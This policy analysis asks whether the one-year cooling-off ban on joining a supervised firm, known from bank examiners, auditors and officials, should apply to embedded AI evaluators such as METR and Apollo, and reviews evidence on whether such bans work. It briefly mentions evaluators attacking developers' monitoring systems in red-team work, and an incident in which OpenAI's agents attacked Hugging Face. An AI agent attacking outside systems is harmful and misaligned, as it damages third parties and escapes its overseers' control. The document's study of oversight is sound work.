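Recusal during job talks does not stop an evaluator from joining a developer the week after publishing a report on it. Bank supervisors, auditors and rating analysts all face some limit on such moves. The bank rules matter most here because AI companies have compared evaluators to bank supervisors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed embedding evaluators in every frontier AI company and cited as a precedent the supervisors who sometimes work alongside bank employees. In October, Anthropic likened METR's team to resident bank examiners. American law requires the most senior of those examiners to wait a year before joining the bank.

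### The American rule for bank examiners

The rule originated in a scandal at Riggs Bank in Washington. In July 2004 a Senate subcommittee reported that Riggs had helped Chile's former dictator, Augusto Pinochet, hide millions of dollars. It also criticised the bank's supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which had known for years that Riggs had weak controls against money laundering. According to the subcommittee, the OCC's examiner in charge at Riggs had advised against formal action in 2001. In 2002 he left the OCC and took a senior job at Riggs.

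The subcommittee didn't prove that he had gone easy on Riggs to get the job. Federal law didn't stop him from taking the job and only limited his later dealings with the government. Congress responded within months with section 6303(b) of the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004. The resulting rule, now 12 U.S.C. 1820(k), applies to examiners who left their agency on or after December 17, 2005.

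Congress left the banking agencies to define a senior examiner. Under the definition they published in the Federal Register's *One-Year Post-Employment Restrictions for Senior Examiners* (2005), a person must meet three conditions:

- The agency has authorised the person to conduct examinations.
- The person has continuing, broad and lead responsibility for examining that particular bank.
- The bank takes up a substantial part of the person's work, which involves routine dealings with its staff.

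Most examiners fall outside this definition. It excludes someone who leads a review of a bank's computer systems, because that is only one part of the bank's supervision. It also excludes examiners who carry out short, periodic examinations or divide their time among many banks. The agencies thought such examiners were unlikely to form the close relationship with one bank that Congress was worried about.

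As of August 2026, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Post-Employment Restrictions for Senior Examiners*, which covers the Federal Reserve, applied to anyone who was a bank's senior examiner for at least two of their last 12 months at the agency. For one year after leaving, they may not knowingly accept pay as an employee, officer, director or consultant from that bank or any company that controls it. The OCC's *One-year post-employment restrictions* and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's *One-year post-employment restriction* have the same two-month minimum.

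The two-month trigger creates a sharp cut-off. Suppose an examiner runs a bank's supervision for the first two months of her final year at the agency, then does other work for ten months and resigns. She has to wait another year before joining the bank, so 22 months pass between her last day supervising it and her first day working for it. If she had handed over the bank a week earlier, she would have fallen short of two months and could have joined it as soon as she left the agency.

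During the cooling-off period, a senior examiner of a bank may not join the bank or its parent company, but may join another of the parent's subsidiaries. The same wording in an AI rule would bar someone who had assessed Google DeepMind from joining DeepMind or its parent, Alphabet, but not Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company. A former examiner can also join a consultancy that advises the bank, as long as they take no part in advising it.

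If an examiner breaks the rule, the agency must seek a fine of up to $250,000, an order that removes them from the bank and bars them from every insured bank for up to five years, or both. The rule includes no penalty for the bank. The head of the agency can waive the ban in individual cases if this would not affect the integrity of the agency's supervision. The agencies said they expected to grant waivers only in special circumstances.

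Only two parties commented on the proposed rules. One, a trade association for banks, asked for no changes, so the industry apparently didn't expect the rules to burden it much. The agencies also planned to tell examiners in writing when they counted as senior. An evaluation organisation could easily do the same, so that its staff would know about a restriction before they looked for a job.

In November 2016, two years after a leak of its confidential documents to Goldman Sachs, the Federal Reserve broadened its policy. It extended the one-year employment ban to deputies and other senior members of the teams that supervise large institutions. It also barred officers of its regional Reserve Banks from representing financial institutions before Federal Reserve staff for a year after leaving, which limits their influence on former colleagues.

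The closest American equivalent to an embedded evaluator may be an examiner of credit unions, which are banks owned by their members. The Code of Federal Regulations' *What special post-employment restrictions apply to senior examiners?* gives the example of a resident examiner who works at one large credit union for two months or more. Work counts towards the two months whether the examiner does it on site or elsewhere. This detail is worth copying because an embedded evaluator can do much of the job from home on a company laptop.

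### Applying the examiner rule to evaluation teams

If the law treated AI developers as banks and evaluation organisations as their supervisors, the METR employee who attacked Anthropic's monitoring systems in March could have joined Anthropic immediately, because the work took only three weeks. So could the two people who did the same at OpenAI in the autumn.

METR's study of research acceleration at Anthropic lasted 11 weeks, long enough to trigger the ban. But the team amounted to only about two and a half full-time staff, so the study may not have been a substantial part of every member's work. Probably only its leader had broad responsibility for the whole assessment. In the case of Apollo's four-month agreement with OpenAI, the ban would likewise cover the leader of Apollo's team of six and perhaps nobody else.

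A literal copy of the rule would therefore miss most AI evaluators, including specialists with important findings. The banking agencies excluded specialists because they expected specialists' relationships with the bank to be weaker. That reasoning doesn't fit an evaluator who works beside a developer's engineers every day, even if only for a month. The Federal Reserve's 2016 policy is a better model because it covers senior people below the team leader.

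### European bank supervisors

European rules for supervisors cover more people than the American rule, usually for a shorter time, and provide for pay during the cooling-off period. Most of Directive (EU) 2024/1619, which amended the EU's main banking directive, began to apply on January 11, 2026. Before then, the rules on supervisors' later jobs varied widely by country.

Staff who were directly involved in supervising a bank must now wait at least six months before working for it, and members of the authority's governing body must wait at least 12 months. The ban includes contracts for professional services, so a supervisor can't avoid it by becoming a consultant. It also covers the bank's parent companies, subsidiaries and affiliates. National law may set longer periods.

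The period runs from the end of the person's direct involvement with the bank, so it can begin before they resign. If someone wants to leave, the authority can move them to unrelated work and keep paying their salary until the period ends. If the ban keeps a former supervisor from taking a job, the directive entitles them to appropriate compensation. Each member state decides what form the compensation takes.

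The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the euro area's largest banks. Its professional staff with at least six months in supervision generally have to wait six months before joining a bank they helped to supervise, and senior staff have to wait a year. The ECB can pay an allowance to staff who are out of work because of the restriction.

ECB staff also have to wait before joining a direct competitor of a bank they supervised, usually for half as long. Charnock and colleagues cited the American examiner rule as a precedent for keeping embedded evaluators from taking a developer's secrets to its rivals. The ECB's competitor rule would have been a better precedent, because the American rule lets examiners join a bank's rivals immediately.

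### Auditors and rating analysts

Auditors and rating analysts work for private firms, as most AI evaluators do, and the companies they assess usually choose and pay those firms. Their cooling-off rules bar fewer jobs than supervisors' rules do, and often put the burden of compliance on the audit firm or rating agency.

Congress passed section 206 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the collapse of the energy company Enron, which had hired many people from its auditor, Arthur Andersen. The section bars a firm from auditing a company if the company's chief executive, finance chief, controller or chief accounting officer used to work for the firm and took part in its audit of the company during the year before the current audit began. The length of the wait therefore depends on the audit calendar. The SEC's rules extend the restriction to other people who oversee the company's financial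 reporting, and exempt most of those who spent ten hours or less on the audit.

Section 206 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act doesn't forbid an auditor to join a company they audited. But if they join too soon, their old firm loses the client and the company has to find another audit firm, so the firm and the company usually have a reason to delay the move.

The section 206 penalty could backfire in AI evaluation. A listed company must have an audit, and changing auditors is expensive, but most developers can still choose whether to invite an evaluator. If hiring one METR researcher disqualified METR from assessing Anthropic for a year, Anthropic could get rid of a strict evaluator with a single hire. A rule based on section 206 would need to require the developer to accept a replacement of similar quality, and few exist.

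In the European Union, Article 22a of the Audit Directive restricts the auditor directly. The partner in charge of auditing a listed company, bank or insurer must wait at least two years before taking a key management position there or joining its board or audit committee. The minimum is one year for partners in charge of auditing other companies, and for any other partners and staff on an audit who are qualified statutory auditors. A more junior accountant who isn't a qualified statutory auditor can leave for the client immediately.

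The EU adopted Regulation (EC) No 1060/2009 after the financial crisis had discredited the rating agencies. It bars a rating analyst from taking a key management position with a company within six months of rating it. The six months run from the rating, so an analyst who has spent the last six months rating other companies can resign and start the new job the next day. The European Securities and Markets Authority can fine the agency for a breach. The regulation also requires agencies to review the past work of analysts who leave for a company they rated.

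A ban on management jobs would do little in AI. Most evaluators who join a developer would probably become researchers or engineers, and even a job well below the executive level can pay several hundred thousand dollars a year.

### Rules for officials and outside experts

The American law that applies to CAISI staff, 18 U.S.C. 207, limits former officials' contact with the government rather than where they can work. In 1978, after Watergate, Congress added a one-year ban on former senior officials lobbying their old agency. For the most senior officials, such as cabinet members, the ban now lasts two years and also covers contact with top officials elsewhere in the government. Anyone who breaks these rules can go to prison for up to a year, or up to five years if the violation is wilful.

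The European Medicines Agency has the opposite concern, that an expert will favour a former employer. According to Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, the agency excludes experts who were employed in the drug industry in the preceding three years. It also counts consultancy and strategic advice, even without a contract or payment. The European Food Safety Authority asks its experts to declare their interests from the past five years. Both agencies publish the declarations.

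Uuk, who works for the Future of Life Institute, wanted the European Commission to let people from AI developers become its AI experts freely until August 2, 2028, because there are so few qualified candidates. But he wanted a ban, in force from the start, on experts joining any provider of general-purpose models for 12 months after their appointment. The final regulation has no such ban.

In this table, "none" under pay means that the rule itself doesn't provide any:

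| Role | Trigger | Length | What is barred | Pay during the wait | Who is punished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US senior bank examiner | Led the bank's examination for two of the last 12 months | 1 year after leaving | Any paid work for the bank or its parent | None | The examiner |
| EU national bank supervisor | Direct involvement in supervising the bank | At least 6 months; 12 for the governing body | Any job or service contract with the bank or its group | Appropriate compensation | Depends on national law |
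| ECB supervisor | At least 6 months in supervision | Usually 6 months; 1 year if senior; less for competitors | Any job with the bank | Allowance if out of work | The staff member |
| US auditor | Worked on the company's audit in the year before the current one | About 1 year | Jobs overseeing financial reporting | None | The audit firm, which loses the client |
| EU auditor | Led the audit, or worked on it as a qualified auditor | Partner in charge: 2 years for listed companies, banks and insurers, 1 for others; other qualified auditors: 1 year | Key management, board and audit committee | None | The auditor, under national law |
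| EU rating analyst | Took part in the rating | 6 months after the rating | Key management | None | The rating agency |
| US federal official | Worked on the matter, was responsible for it, or held a senior post | Permanent, 2 years or 1 year | Certain contacts with the government | None | The former official |
| EMA expert | Recent employment in the drug industry | 3 years before serving | Serving as an expert | Not applicable | The expert, who loses the role |

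None of these rules bans people from working in the industry as a whole. The rules that bar all jobs, including junior ones, apply to public supervisors. For private assessors, who are most like evaluators at METR or Apollo, lawmakers have mostly restricted senior posts.

### How far AI evaluators resemble bank examiners

A bank can't refuse an examination. By law, its supervisor can demand its records, order it to stop a risky practice, fine it and remove its executives. The supervisor also controls the examination report, and the bank needs permission to disclose it. In AI, the developer has much of that control. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence behind METR's November assessment, and could have vetoed the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, who expected different terms in future.

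A bank has more to gain from a lenient examiner than a developer has from a lenient evaluator, because the examiner can spare the bank a fine or a formal order. The developer usually gets only a more flattering report, though that may be worth a lot if investors and legislators read it. A developer, however, can retaliate against a strict evaluator by not inviting them back, whereas a bank can't end its own supervision.

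Bank examiners usually have permanent jobs at public agencies large enough to reassign them to examine another bank. AI evaluators mostly work for nonprofits and small companies, on projects that last weeks or months. Six months' full pay for a departing METR researcher would cost $125,000 to $225,000, based on the salaries METR advertised early this year. METR could afford that occasionally, given the money it has raised, but a smaller organisation might not be able to.

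A one-year ban would restrict an AI evaluator much more than it would a bank examiner, even if the wording were identical, because the evaluator has fewer possible employers. The United States has more than 4,000 insured banks, so an examiner who can't join one of them for a year has plenty of other choices, including its direct competitors. METR did all twelve of its joint model evaluations with OpenAI or Anthropic, so a researcher who had worked on both companies' models would be barred from the two most obvious employers in the field.

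**How quickly knowledge ages.** American regulators examine most banks every 12 to 18 months, and a bank's loans and controls often change little in between. AI developers can release several models in that time. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI now helps build the next generation. Details of an unreleased model might be of little use to a rival six months later, so a ban meant only to protect secrets could be shorter than one in banking. Some secrets stay useful longer, such as a promising research direction or a flaw the developer hasn't fixed.

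A cooling-off period discourages evaluators from softening their findings by making a future job at the company they assess less valuable and less certain. This effect doesn't weaken just because models improve quickly. It may even get stronger, because evaluators who think the next year will be decisive for AI will be especially reluctant to spend it waiting. But that would also make the ban a heavier burden on evaluators who never softened anything.

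The American definition of a senior bank examiner covers people who concentrate on one bank, but an AI evaluator may work with several rivals. METR saw the most capable internal models of four developers for its *Frontier Risk Report*. According to its list of updates, it also published work on OpenAI's and Anthropic's internal systems within two weeks of each other this autumn. That definition could exempt an evaluator who divides their time between four developers, even though that person knows more companies' secrets than anyone else. But banning them from joining any of the four could keep them out of most of the frontier industry. The ECB's compromise of a full wait before joining the supervised bank and a shorter one before joining its competitors looks more workable.

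### Gyges's objection and the best reply

Gyges argued in September that the comparison with bank examiners fails completely. This was soon after Amodei's essay and about a month before Anthropic announced METR's employee-like access. Gyges objects most to METR's lack of independence, citing social ties between its staff and AI company employees. A lesser objection is that METR lacks authority. Bank supervisors work for the government and have legal powers, while METR has only the access Anthropic gives it and could lose that access if it caused trouble. Gyges adds that Anthropic could at least have signed a legal agreement giving a real auditor enforceable powers.

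Gyges also doubts that METR's few dozen staff are enough to check a company with thousands of employees. Money is another concern, as Gyges values the free model usage METR gets from developers at millions of dollars. METR has also received $10 million from a programme at the research organisation RAND. Coefficient Giving, a funder whose main donors are investors in Anthropic, paid for that programme. Gyges suspects the money was always meant for METR but admits to having no proof.

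Bank examiners can only refer suspected crimes to prosecutors, so Gyges goes too far in writing that bank regulators will send bank employees to prison. Gyges also believes that societies mostly allow self-regulation in entertainment, such as age ratings for films, but American stockbrokers are a large exception. A private body called FINRA writes and enforces many of their rules under the SEC's supervision. The example still supports the point about authority, because FINRA's members can't opt out of its oversight and keep trading with the public.

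METR can fairly reply that it never claimed to have a regulator's powers. In an older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said it had not meant to claim to be "providing meaningful oversight or accountability". Amodei's claim was also narrower than the one Gyges attacks. He cited banking as a precedent for placing outsiders among employees and did not write that they would have a supervisor's powers. But a reader could easily have thought they would, and he offered the arrangement as the key to verifying developers' promises.

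Another reply is that good access is useful even without authority. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught last summer's incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. An embedded evaluator might have noticed it, and a public warning can put pressure on a company that no regulator has the power to stop. But that pressure depends on the evaluator's willingness to publish, which the prospect of a job at the company might weaken.

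Leicht's *Send Them In* has the best reply to Gyges's post, although it was written earlier. Leicht accepts that evaluators who get on well with developers are less likely to be hard on them, and says this is a much bigger problem while developers can choose whether to be evaluated. He proposes that the government secure the evaluators' access and have them report to it, which would let them be tougher. He prefers private evaluators to officials because the government lacks the necessary expertise and putting its own staff inside companies would be more intrusive.

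In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) later included embedded evaluators among five principles for future legislation. If Congress made the access compulsory, Anthropic could no longer remove METR at will, and Gyges's objection about authority would be much weaker. Until then, Gyges is right about the legal position, and the comparison with bank examiners describes Amodei's hopes more than the current arrangement.

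A government mandate would not end job offers or the friendships that worry Gyges most. Leicht suggests rotating evaluators and having more evaluation organisations, but admits this would not remove the risk. Rotation is standard in bank supervision, where the ECB normally replaces the leaders of its supervisory teams after three to five years. It would be much harder for METR, which has a few dozen staff, some of whom are the only people who know how to run a particular test.

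Evaluators have weaker legal powers than bank examiners, but that is not a good reason to exempt them from a cooling-off period. The American banking agencies justified their cooling-off rule by the examiner's long and close relationship with one bank. METR's team is forming the same kind of relationship with Anthropic, and it has less protection than an examiner if it wants to publish something the company dislikes.

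## Evidence on whether cooling-off periods work

The United States has had laws intended to restrict moves between government and private employers since at least the late 1800s, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Branch Service and the "Revolving Door" in Cabinet Departments*. Researchers have tested the effects of only a few of these laws. Their results suggest that cooling-off periods reduce the moves they restrict, at least until the periods end. It is less clear that they reduce bias in anyone's judgment, and they may discourage good people from taking the jobs they cover.

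These are separate outcomes, and most studies measure only one. A rule could halve the number of evaluators who join developers without making any assessment stricter, for instance if the people it stopped had never been biased. The grades below are for the professions studied. None of the studies covers AI evaluators, so the last column is a judgment about how similar their situation is.

| Outcome | Grade | How far it carries over to AI evaluators |
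|---|---|---|
| Fewer moves | Supported while the restriction lasts; weaker afterwards | Fairly well, if the rule is enforceable |
| Less biased judgment | Mixed | Poorly, because the judgments are so different |
| Better or worse recruitment | Mixed, with more signs of harm than of benefit | The direction is plausible, but the size is unknown |

### Fewer moves

The clearest figures are for American state legislators. By December 2025, forty states had passed laws that make former legislators wait before they lobby, usually for one year. States passed these laws at different times, so *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection* (Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues, 2026) could compare changes in states that had adopted a law with changes over the same years in states that had not. This comparison removes nationwide trends. The share of legislators who registered as lobbyists within a year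 of leaving office fell by 3.9 percentage points from 6.1%, a drop of 64%.

The share of former legislators who registered as lobbyists within two years also fell, by 5.4 percentage points from 9.4%. Most of the bans last a year, so if former legislators had simply obeyed the law and waited, they would have registered in the second year and the two-year figure would hardly have changed. Some of them apparently found other work or took longer to become lobbyists.

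For congressional staff, the rules may have done more to delay moves into lobbying than to prevent them. The Honest Leadership and Open Government Act of 2007 tightened the one-year limits on lobbying by former staff who had earned at least 75% of a member's salary. Drutman and Cain's *Congressional Staff and the Revolving Door* (2014) found that the share of these senior staff who became lobbyists within a year then fell faster than the share of other staff who did. The decline was much more noticeable in the Senate, which had adopted tougher rules than the House. However, the abstract of an early draft, reproduced on Election Law Blog, reports a much smaller effect on whether staff ever became lobbyists.

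Employers also shifted their demand to high-level Senate committee staff whom the new rules did not cover, and to House committee staff, whose restrictions were weaker. A developer that couldn't hire the leader of an evaluation team for a year might likewise hire the deputy, who would know nearly as much.

The evidence on regulators is thinner. In *What Do Revolving-Door Laws Do?*, Law and Long (2012) could trace the next jobs of 97 of the 129 state utility commissioners who left between 1994 and 2005. Commissioners from states that barred them from working on their old cases were about 40 percentage points less likely to take a private-sector job of any kind. This comparison is between states, not before and after a law, so other differences between the states might explain the result. Law and Long also advise caution because the sample is small.

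A ban on joining a developer should be at least as effective as these rules while it lasts. The laws on legislators and staff restrict lobbying, which can be hard to distinguish from giving advice, whereas a developer knows whether it employs someone. There are also few frontier developers to watch. The main doubt is that a California court would probably refuse to enforce a ban in an evaluator's employment contract.

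### Avoiding the trigger

Some officials arrange their careers so that a cooling-off period never applies to them. The federal one-year ban on senior officials contacting their old agency depends on a basic pay threshold, which was $172,400 in 2021. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, searched about 22 million annual pay records from 2004 to 2021 for people who kept their pay just below the threshold.

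For each agency, the researchers fitted a smooth curve to the distribution of salaries, excluding those near the threshold, and compared the number of employees the curve predicted there with the actual number. Too many employees just below the threshold, matched by too few just above it, would suggest that some had held their pay down. This pattern appeared at 33 of 166 agencies, including the SEC and two bank regulators, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. At those agencies, roughly half of the employees whom the curve placed just above the threshold had stayed under it. Those who gave up the most pay to do so lost about $6,400 a year on average across the agencies.

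Federal salaries also bunch at the top of each pay grade, so a cluster alone is weak evidence. The SEC is a good test case because its staff were exempt from the ban for about a decade, until 2014. Their pay began to cluster below the threshold only when the exemption ended. Kalmenovitz and his co-authors also repeated the search around a made-up threshold $20,000 lower and found clusters at just two agencies.

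People who stayed just under the threshold were more likely than similar colleagues to leave government. Those who left were more than twice as likely as the average leaver to become lobbyists, although very few in either group did. The ban therefore did not cover some of the officials it was most relevant to.

In *Sorting for K Street*, Wirsching found the same behaviour in Congress. Records of all congressional staff from 2001 to 2016 show that pay clustered below the 75% threshold after the 2007 reform. Members of Congress set their own staff's pay, so they may have helped staff stay below it.

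An evaluation organisation could avoid a rule like the one for bank examiners even more easily, because it could change an evaluator's job title or end an assignment just before the two-month mark without cutting the evaluator's pay.

### Less biased judgment

The best evidence that cooling-off periods change decisions comes from local government borrowing. A city that issues bonds usually negotiates their terms with an underwriter, an investment bank that buys the bonds and resells them. City officials sometimes go on to work for these banks. Brancaccio and Kang (2025) argue in *Search Frictions and Product Design in the Municipal Bond Market* that underwriters profit from complicated bonds because other dealers find them harder to trade. They studied bonds issued from 2010 to 2013, when several states introduced revolving-door laws. After a state adopted such a law, nonstandard features,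 such as unusual repayment terms, became 6% less common on average.

Officials made these decisions while still in government, negotiating with the type of firm that might later hire them. An evaluator who negotiates redactions with a developer is in a similar position, so this study is more relevant to AI than its subject suggests. The laws seem to have made officials less accommodating to banks, but the benefit to the public is uncertain. Nonstandard features can give a city more flexibility in repaying its debt, and Brancaccio and Kang found that these features reduce the risk of default.

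Kalmenovitz and his co-authors also used the end of the SEC's exemption to test whether the ban affected lawyers' enforcement decisions. Using data from 2010 to 2017, they compared enforcement lawyers earning up to $5,000 above the threshold with those earning up to $5,000 below it. Once the ban applied, lawyers above the threshold became 35 percentage points more likely to bring an enforcement action in a given year, relative to those below it. The difference was larger for contested cases than for settlements. They conclude that lawyers with worse outside prospects became less lenient.

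The ban may instead have sorted lawyers by their career plans without making any of them tougher. In the simplest version of the comparison, lawyers above the threshold brought cases about as often as before, while those below it brought far fewer. The share of lawyers below the threshold also rose from 64% to 94%, and the few still above it may never have cared much about leaving. Kalmenovitz and his co-authors adjusted for the growing number of lawyers below the threshold, but they compared the two groups and did not track how each lawyer changed.

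Law and Long used electricity prices from 1960 to 1996 to look for bias among utility commissioners. If commissioners had been favouring utilities in the hope of jobs, prices should have fallen when states restricted those jobs. Averaged over all the years after a law, prices did not change detectably for households, businesses or industry. But in a year-by-year analysis, industrial prices were 5–9% lower for the first four years, and then the effect disappeared.

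Even the temporary effect is uncertain. Industrial prices in those states were already an estimated 3–4% lower in the five years before the laws, though this could be due to chance. Law and Long suggest that utilities eventually had to pass on rising costs, or found other ways to influence commissioners. They also point out that large industrial customers could still hire former commissioners, so the laws may have replaced one source of favouritism with another. Similarly, an AI evaluator who cannot join the developer under assessment might try to please its rival instead.

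Investors seem to have thought that restrictions made connections less valuable. Law and Long cite a 2001 study by Gely and Zardkoohi of companies with ties to US cabinet members. These companies' shares did unusually well after appointments by Presidents Carter, Reagan and George H. W. Bush, but less well after appointments by President Clinton, whose administration tightened the rules. However, the presidents differed in many other ways, and share prices reflect how investors expected officials to behave, which may differ from how they did behave.

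Menon and Williams's data, the best-known evidence on auditors, come from before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's one-year cooling-off rule existed, so they can't show whether it worked. Comparing accounts from before and after 2002 wouldn't settle the question either, because the same law created a new inspector of audit firms, required the firms to rotate their lead partners, and made companies report on their internal controls. Any of these changes could have improved the accounts.

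A related rule may even keep out useful people. Stock exchange rules generally require a former partner of an audit firm who worked on a company's audit to wait three years before joining its audit committee, the part of the board that oversees the audit. Naiker and Sharma (2009), in *Former Audit Partners on the Audit Committee and Internal Control Deficiencies*, found that companies with former audit partners on this committee reported fewer weaknesses in their internal controls, even when the partners came from the current auditor. In a 2013 paper with a third author, they found that such companies did not buy more consulting and other non-audit services from their auditor.

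These results contradict the usual worry that former partners will weaken the audit. They are not conclusive, because auditors help decide what counts as a weakness, and a lenient auditor would also report fewer weaknesses. But someone who knows how audits work is plausibly good at overseeing them. A former evaluator could similarly improve a developer's safety oversight, and a cooling-off period would delay that benefit.

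The results on judgment are mixed, and they carry over poorly to AI. They concern prices, bond terms and numbers of enforcement cases, whereas an evaluator's bias would more likely affect the wording of a risk judgment. The studies also don't test whether a rule stops people from favouring the particular firm they later join, as patent examiners did. New work continues to find similar bias in other fields. Miller and Curry (2026) report that federal prosecutors who leave for private practice are more lenient towards corporate defendants than colleagues who stay. Such findings are a reason to try a cooling-off period, but they don't show that it works.

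### Better or worse recruitment

A cooling-off period makes a job less attractive to anyone who sees it as a step towards a better-paid one. Fisman and colleagues show this in a simple three-period model. Suppose an ordinary private job is worth $100,000 a period, lobbying is worth $130,000, and holding office is worth only $50,000, counting both salary and satisfaction. Someone who serves one term and then lobbies for two periods gets $310,000, slightly more than the $300,000 from staying in private work. If a law makes them spend the second period in an ordinary job, their total falls to $280,000, so they never run for office.

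The law makes no difference to someone who values holding office at $140,000 a period, because they would stay in office anyway. The model therefore predicts fewer candidates overall and a larger share who care strongly about the work or the cause.

The data on state elections mostly support the model. After a state adopted a revolving-door law, the average number of new candidates in a race fell by 0.14, or about 15%, from 0.92. The share of candidates who ran unopposed rose by 9.4 percentage points from 31%. Independents and moderates dropped out at higher rates than other candidates. The model also predicts a loss of able candidates, but the results on education, the main measure of ability, were mixed.

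Law and Long (2011), in *Revolving door laws and state public utility commissioners*, found that commissioners in states with revolving-door laws had less expertise. In their 2012 paper, they also report anecdotally that several government lawyers in New York left after the state in 1987 restricted the jobs they could take later. By contrast, Gamalerio and Trombetta (2023), cited by Fisman and colleagues, found that restrictions on the later jobs of local politicians in Italy led to better-educated politicians. The Italian rules mainly restricted jobs in state-owned companies and the bureaucracy, which may have appealed most to politicians with few other options.

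The studies also found different effects on how long people stay in office. Under lobbying bans, state legislators became 3.7 percentage points more likely to run for re-election, from a base of 78%, probably because leaving had become less rewarding. Utility commissioners who couldn't work on their old cases after leaving served about three years less than other commissioners, when average tenure was under seven years. Law and Long's explanation is that every extra year adds cases that a commissioner can't work on later. A one-year lobbying ban, by contrast, doesn't get longer with a legislator's time in office.

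The commissioners' situation is closer to AI evaluators'. If a cooling-off period covers every developer an evaluator has recently assessed, each new developer they assess removes another possible employer. An evaluator who already can't join OpenAI for a year might refuse to work on an Anthropic model or leave before the assignment begins. Evaluation organisations have few experienced people, so they can't ignore this risk.

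The number of people a cooling-off rule would deter from becoming evaluators depends on what they could earn elsewhere and during the wait. A tester at the UK AI Security Institute on £65,000 might well have taken the job as a route to a developer, like a politician who plans to lobby after leaving office. METR pays far more, so a later job at a developer matters less to its staff. An evaluator who is allowed to join a rival developer during the wait loses little. The rule would be least likely to deter people who chose the work because they worry about AI. A team made up mostly of such people might be harder to influence, but developers would find it easier to dismiss as hostile.

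### Longer bans or closer monitoring

Lengthening a cooling-off period may have little effect. Strickland's *The Declining Value of Revolving-Door Lobbyists* (2020) found that longer periods had little or no effect on how many state legislators became lobbyists. Fisman and colleagues could not usefully compare lengths because 82% of the states they studied had one-year periods. Florida adopted a six-year ban in 2022, too late to be included in their data.

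Other research suggests that a year may be too short. Emery and Faccio linked gains in government contracts to appointees who had left an agency up to two years earlier, so a former official's knowledge or contacts may still be valuable in the second year. Kubic, Silva and Toynbee studied SEC staff who review filings from companies they have past ties to. They suggest in the McCombs School of Business' *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?* that professional loyalties may outlast restrictions of one to two years. But Toynbee warns in the school's *Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight* that a longer period might be hard to apply with limited staff. The SEC study concerns people who came from industry, so it is more relevant to rules about assessing a former employer. Neither study tests the effect of lengthening a cooling-off period.

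Kalmenovitz and his co-authors used a model of federal careers to estimate the effect of a longer ban. In the model, leniency raises an official's future pay but carries a risk that a watchdog will discover it. Doubling the ban to two years reduces leniency by 0.5% and the supply of people willing to work for the government by 0.13%. Abolishing the ban increases leniency by 1.7%. The estimates differ between versions of the paper, and *Closing the Revolving Door*, a summary from the business school Drexel LeBow, puts the last figure at almost 3%. The effects are small in either version, partly because officials can stay under the threshold and partly because a year is a small part of a career.

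Doubling the cost of leniency in the model, to represent closer monitoring, reduces leniency by 50% and the supply of staff by 4%. The 50% figure follows almost entirely from how the model assumes benefits and costs vary with leniency. In simplified form, an official gains *bx* from an amount *x* of leniency, at an expected cost of ½*cx*², so the best choice is *x* = *b*/*c*. Doubling *c* therefore halves *x*, regardless of the data. The model also assumes that an agency could double this cost, and does not estimate how much extra monitoring that would take.

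Still, the comparison is useful for AI evaluators. In the earlier illustration, a senior evaluator could expect to gain $100,000 from softening a finding and to lose $50,000. If a cooling-off period removed one of the five years of higher pay behind that gain, the gain would fall to $80,000, still more than the expected loss. Doubling the chance of detection would raise the expected loss to $100,000, cancelling the original gain. A cooling-off period would work better than doubling detection if developers withdrew their offers instead of waiting a year, as some probably would in such a fast-moving field.

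### Why better evidence is hard to get

Governments often adopt these rules after a scandal, as Congress did with bank examiners after Riggs, which makes it hard to tell whether the rule caused any later improvement. A scandal also makes managers more careful and journalists more watchful, and an unusually bad year is likely to be followed by a better one anyway. Law and Long had a reasonable answer to this problem. The laws they studied covered state employees in general and hardly ever mentioned utility commissioners, and electricity prices did not predict which states would adopt them. A rule written specifically for AI evaluators would probably follow an incident in AI evaluation, so comparing assessments before and after it would be less reliable.

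Studies based on lobbying registers can also overstate how well cooling-off periods work. A former official who advises a company's lobbyists behind the scenes may never appear in a register, so if a law pushes people from lobbying into this kind of advice, researchers will see fewer registered lobbyists and count the law as a success. Similarly, evaluators could join a law firm or consultancy that works for the developer they assessed, and a count of developers' new employees would miss them.

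Small samples are a problem even where the records are good. The 2005 rule covers only a few bank examiners, and the CVs that Lucca and colleagues collected don't show which ones. A researcher would need the agencies' internal assignment records and confidential ratings to learn whether the rule changed how strictly examiners treated banks.

AI evaluation organisations have the assignments, but very few staff. If a tenth of METR's 35 staff left for developers each year, and a new rule cut that by 64%, expected departures would fall from about three and a half a year to just over one. Even without the rule, a drop that large would happen by chance in some years.

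## Writing a cooling-off period for AI evaluators

Researchers haven't tested a cooling-off period on AI evaluators, and the results from other professions don't show conclusively what one should look like. Anyone drafting a rule has to decide whom it covers, which employers and jobs it rules out, how long it lasts, when the clock starts, who pays during the wait and what exceptions to allow. Two drafts written for AI cover some of these points.

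### Two drafts that didn't become law

Uuk's April 2026 proposal for the Future of Life Institute is more complete. It covers the independent experts whom the European Commission appoints to evaluate models under the AI Act. For 12 months after an appointment ends, an expert could not take a job with any provider of general-purpose models or form other ties with one. Uuk argues that experts might otherwise write favourable assessments to secure a job. During the appointment, experts could have no ties to any provider, and the ban would also cover research funding, computing access, advisory board seats and the current interests of close relatives.

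Uuk is more lenient about past ties. Until August 2, 2028, people could come straight from a developer without restriction, because so few others are qualified. After that date, a conflicting tie to any provider in the previous 12 months would automatically exclude an expert. The Commission would also weigh older ties, up to 36 months back, but only those with the provider under evaluation. A researcher who left Anthropic for METR this autumn could therefore evaluate an OpenAI model in late 2028, but the Commission would have to consider the old job before letting them evaluate Claude.

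The proposal would also require experts to publish their interests from the past three years, along with those of close relatives. An expert who noticed a possible conflict would have to tell the Commission immediately and withdraw until it decided what to do. The Commission would have to dismiss an expert who hid a material conflict, or whose independence was compromised or reasonably appeared to be.

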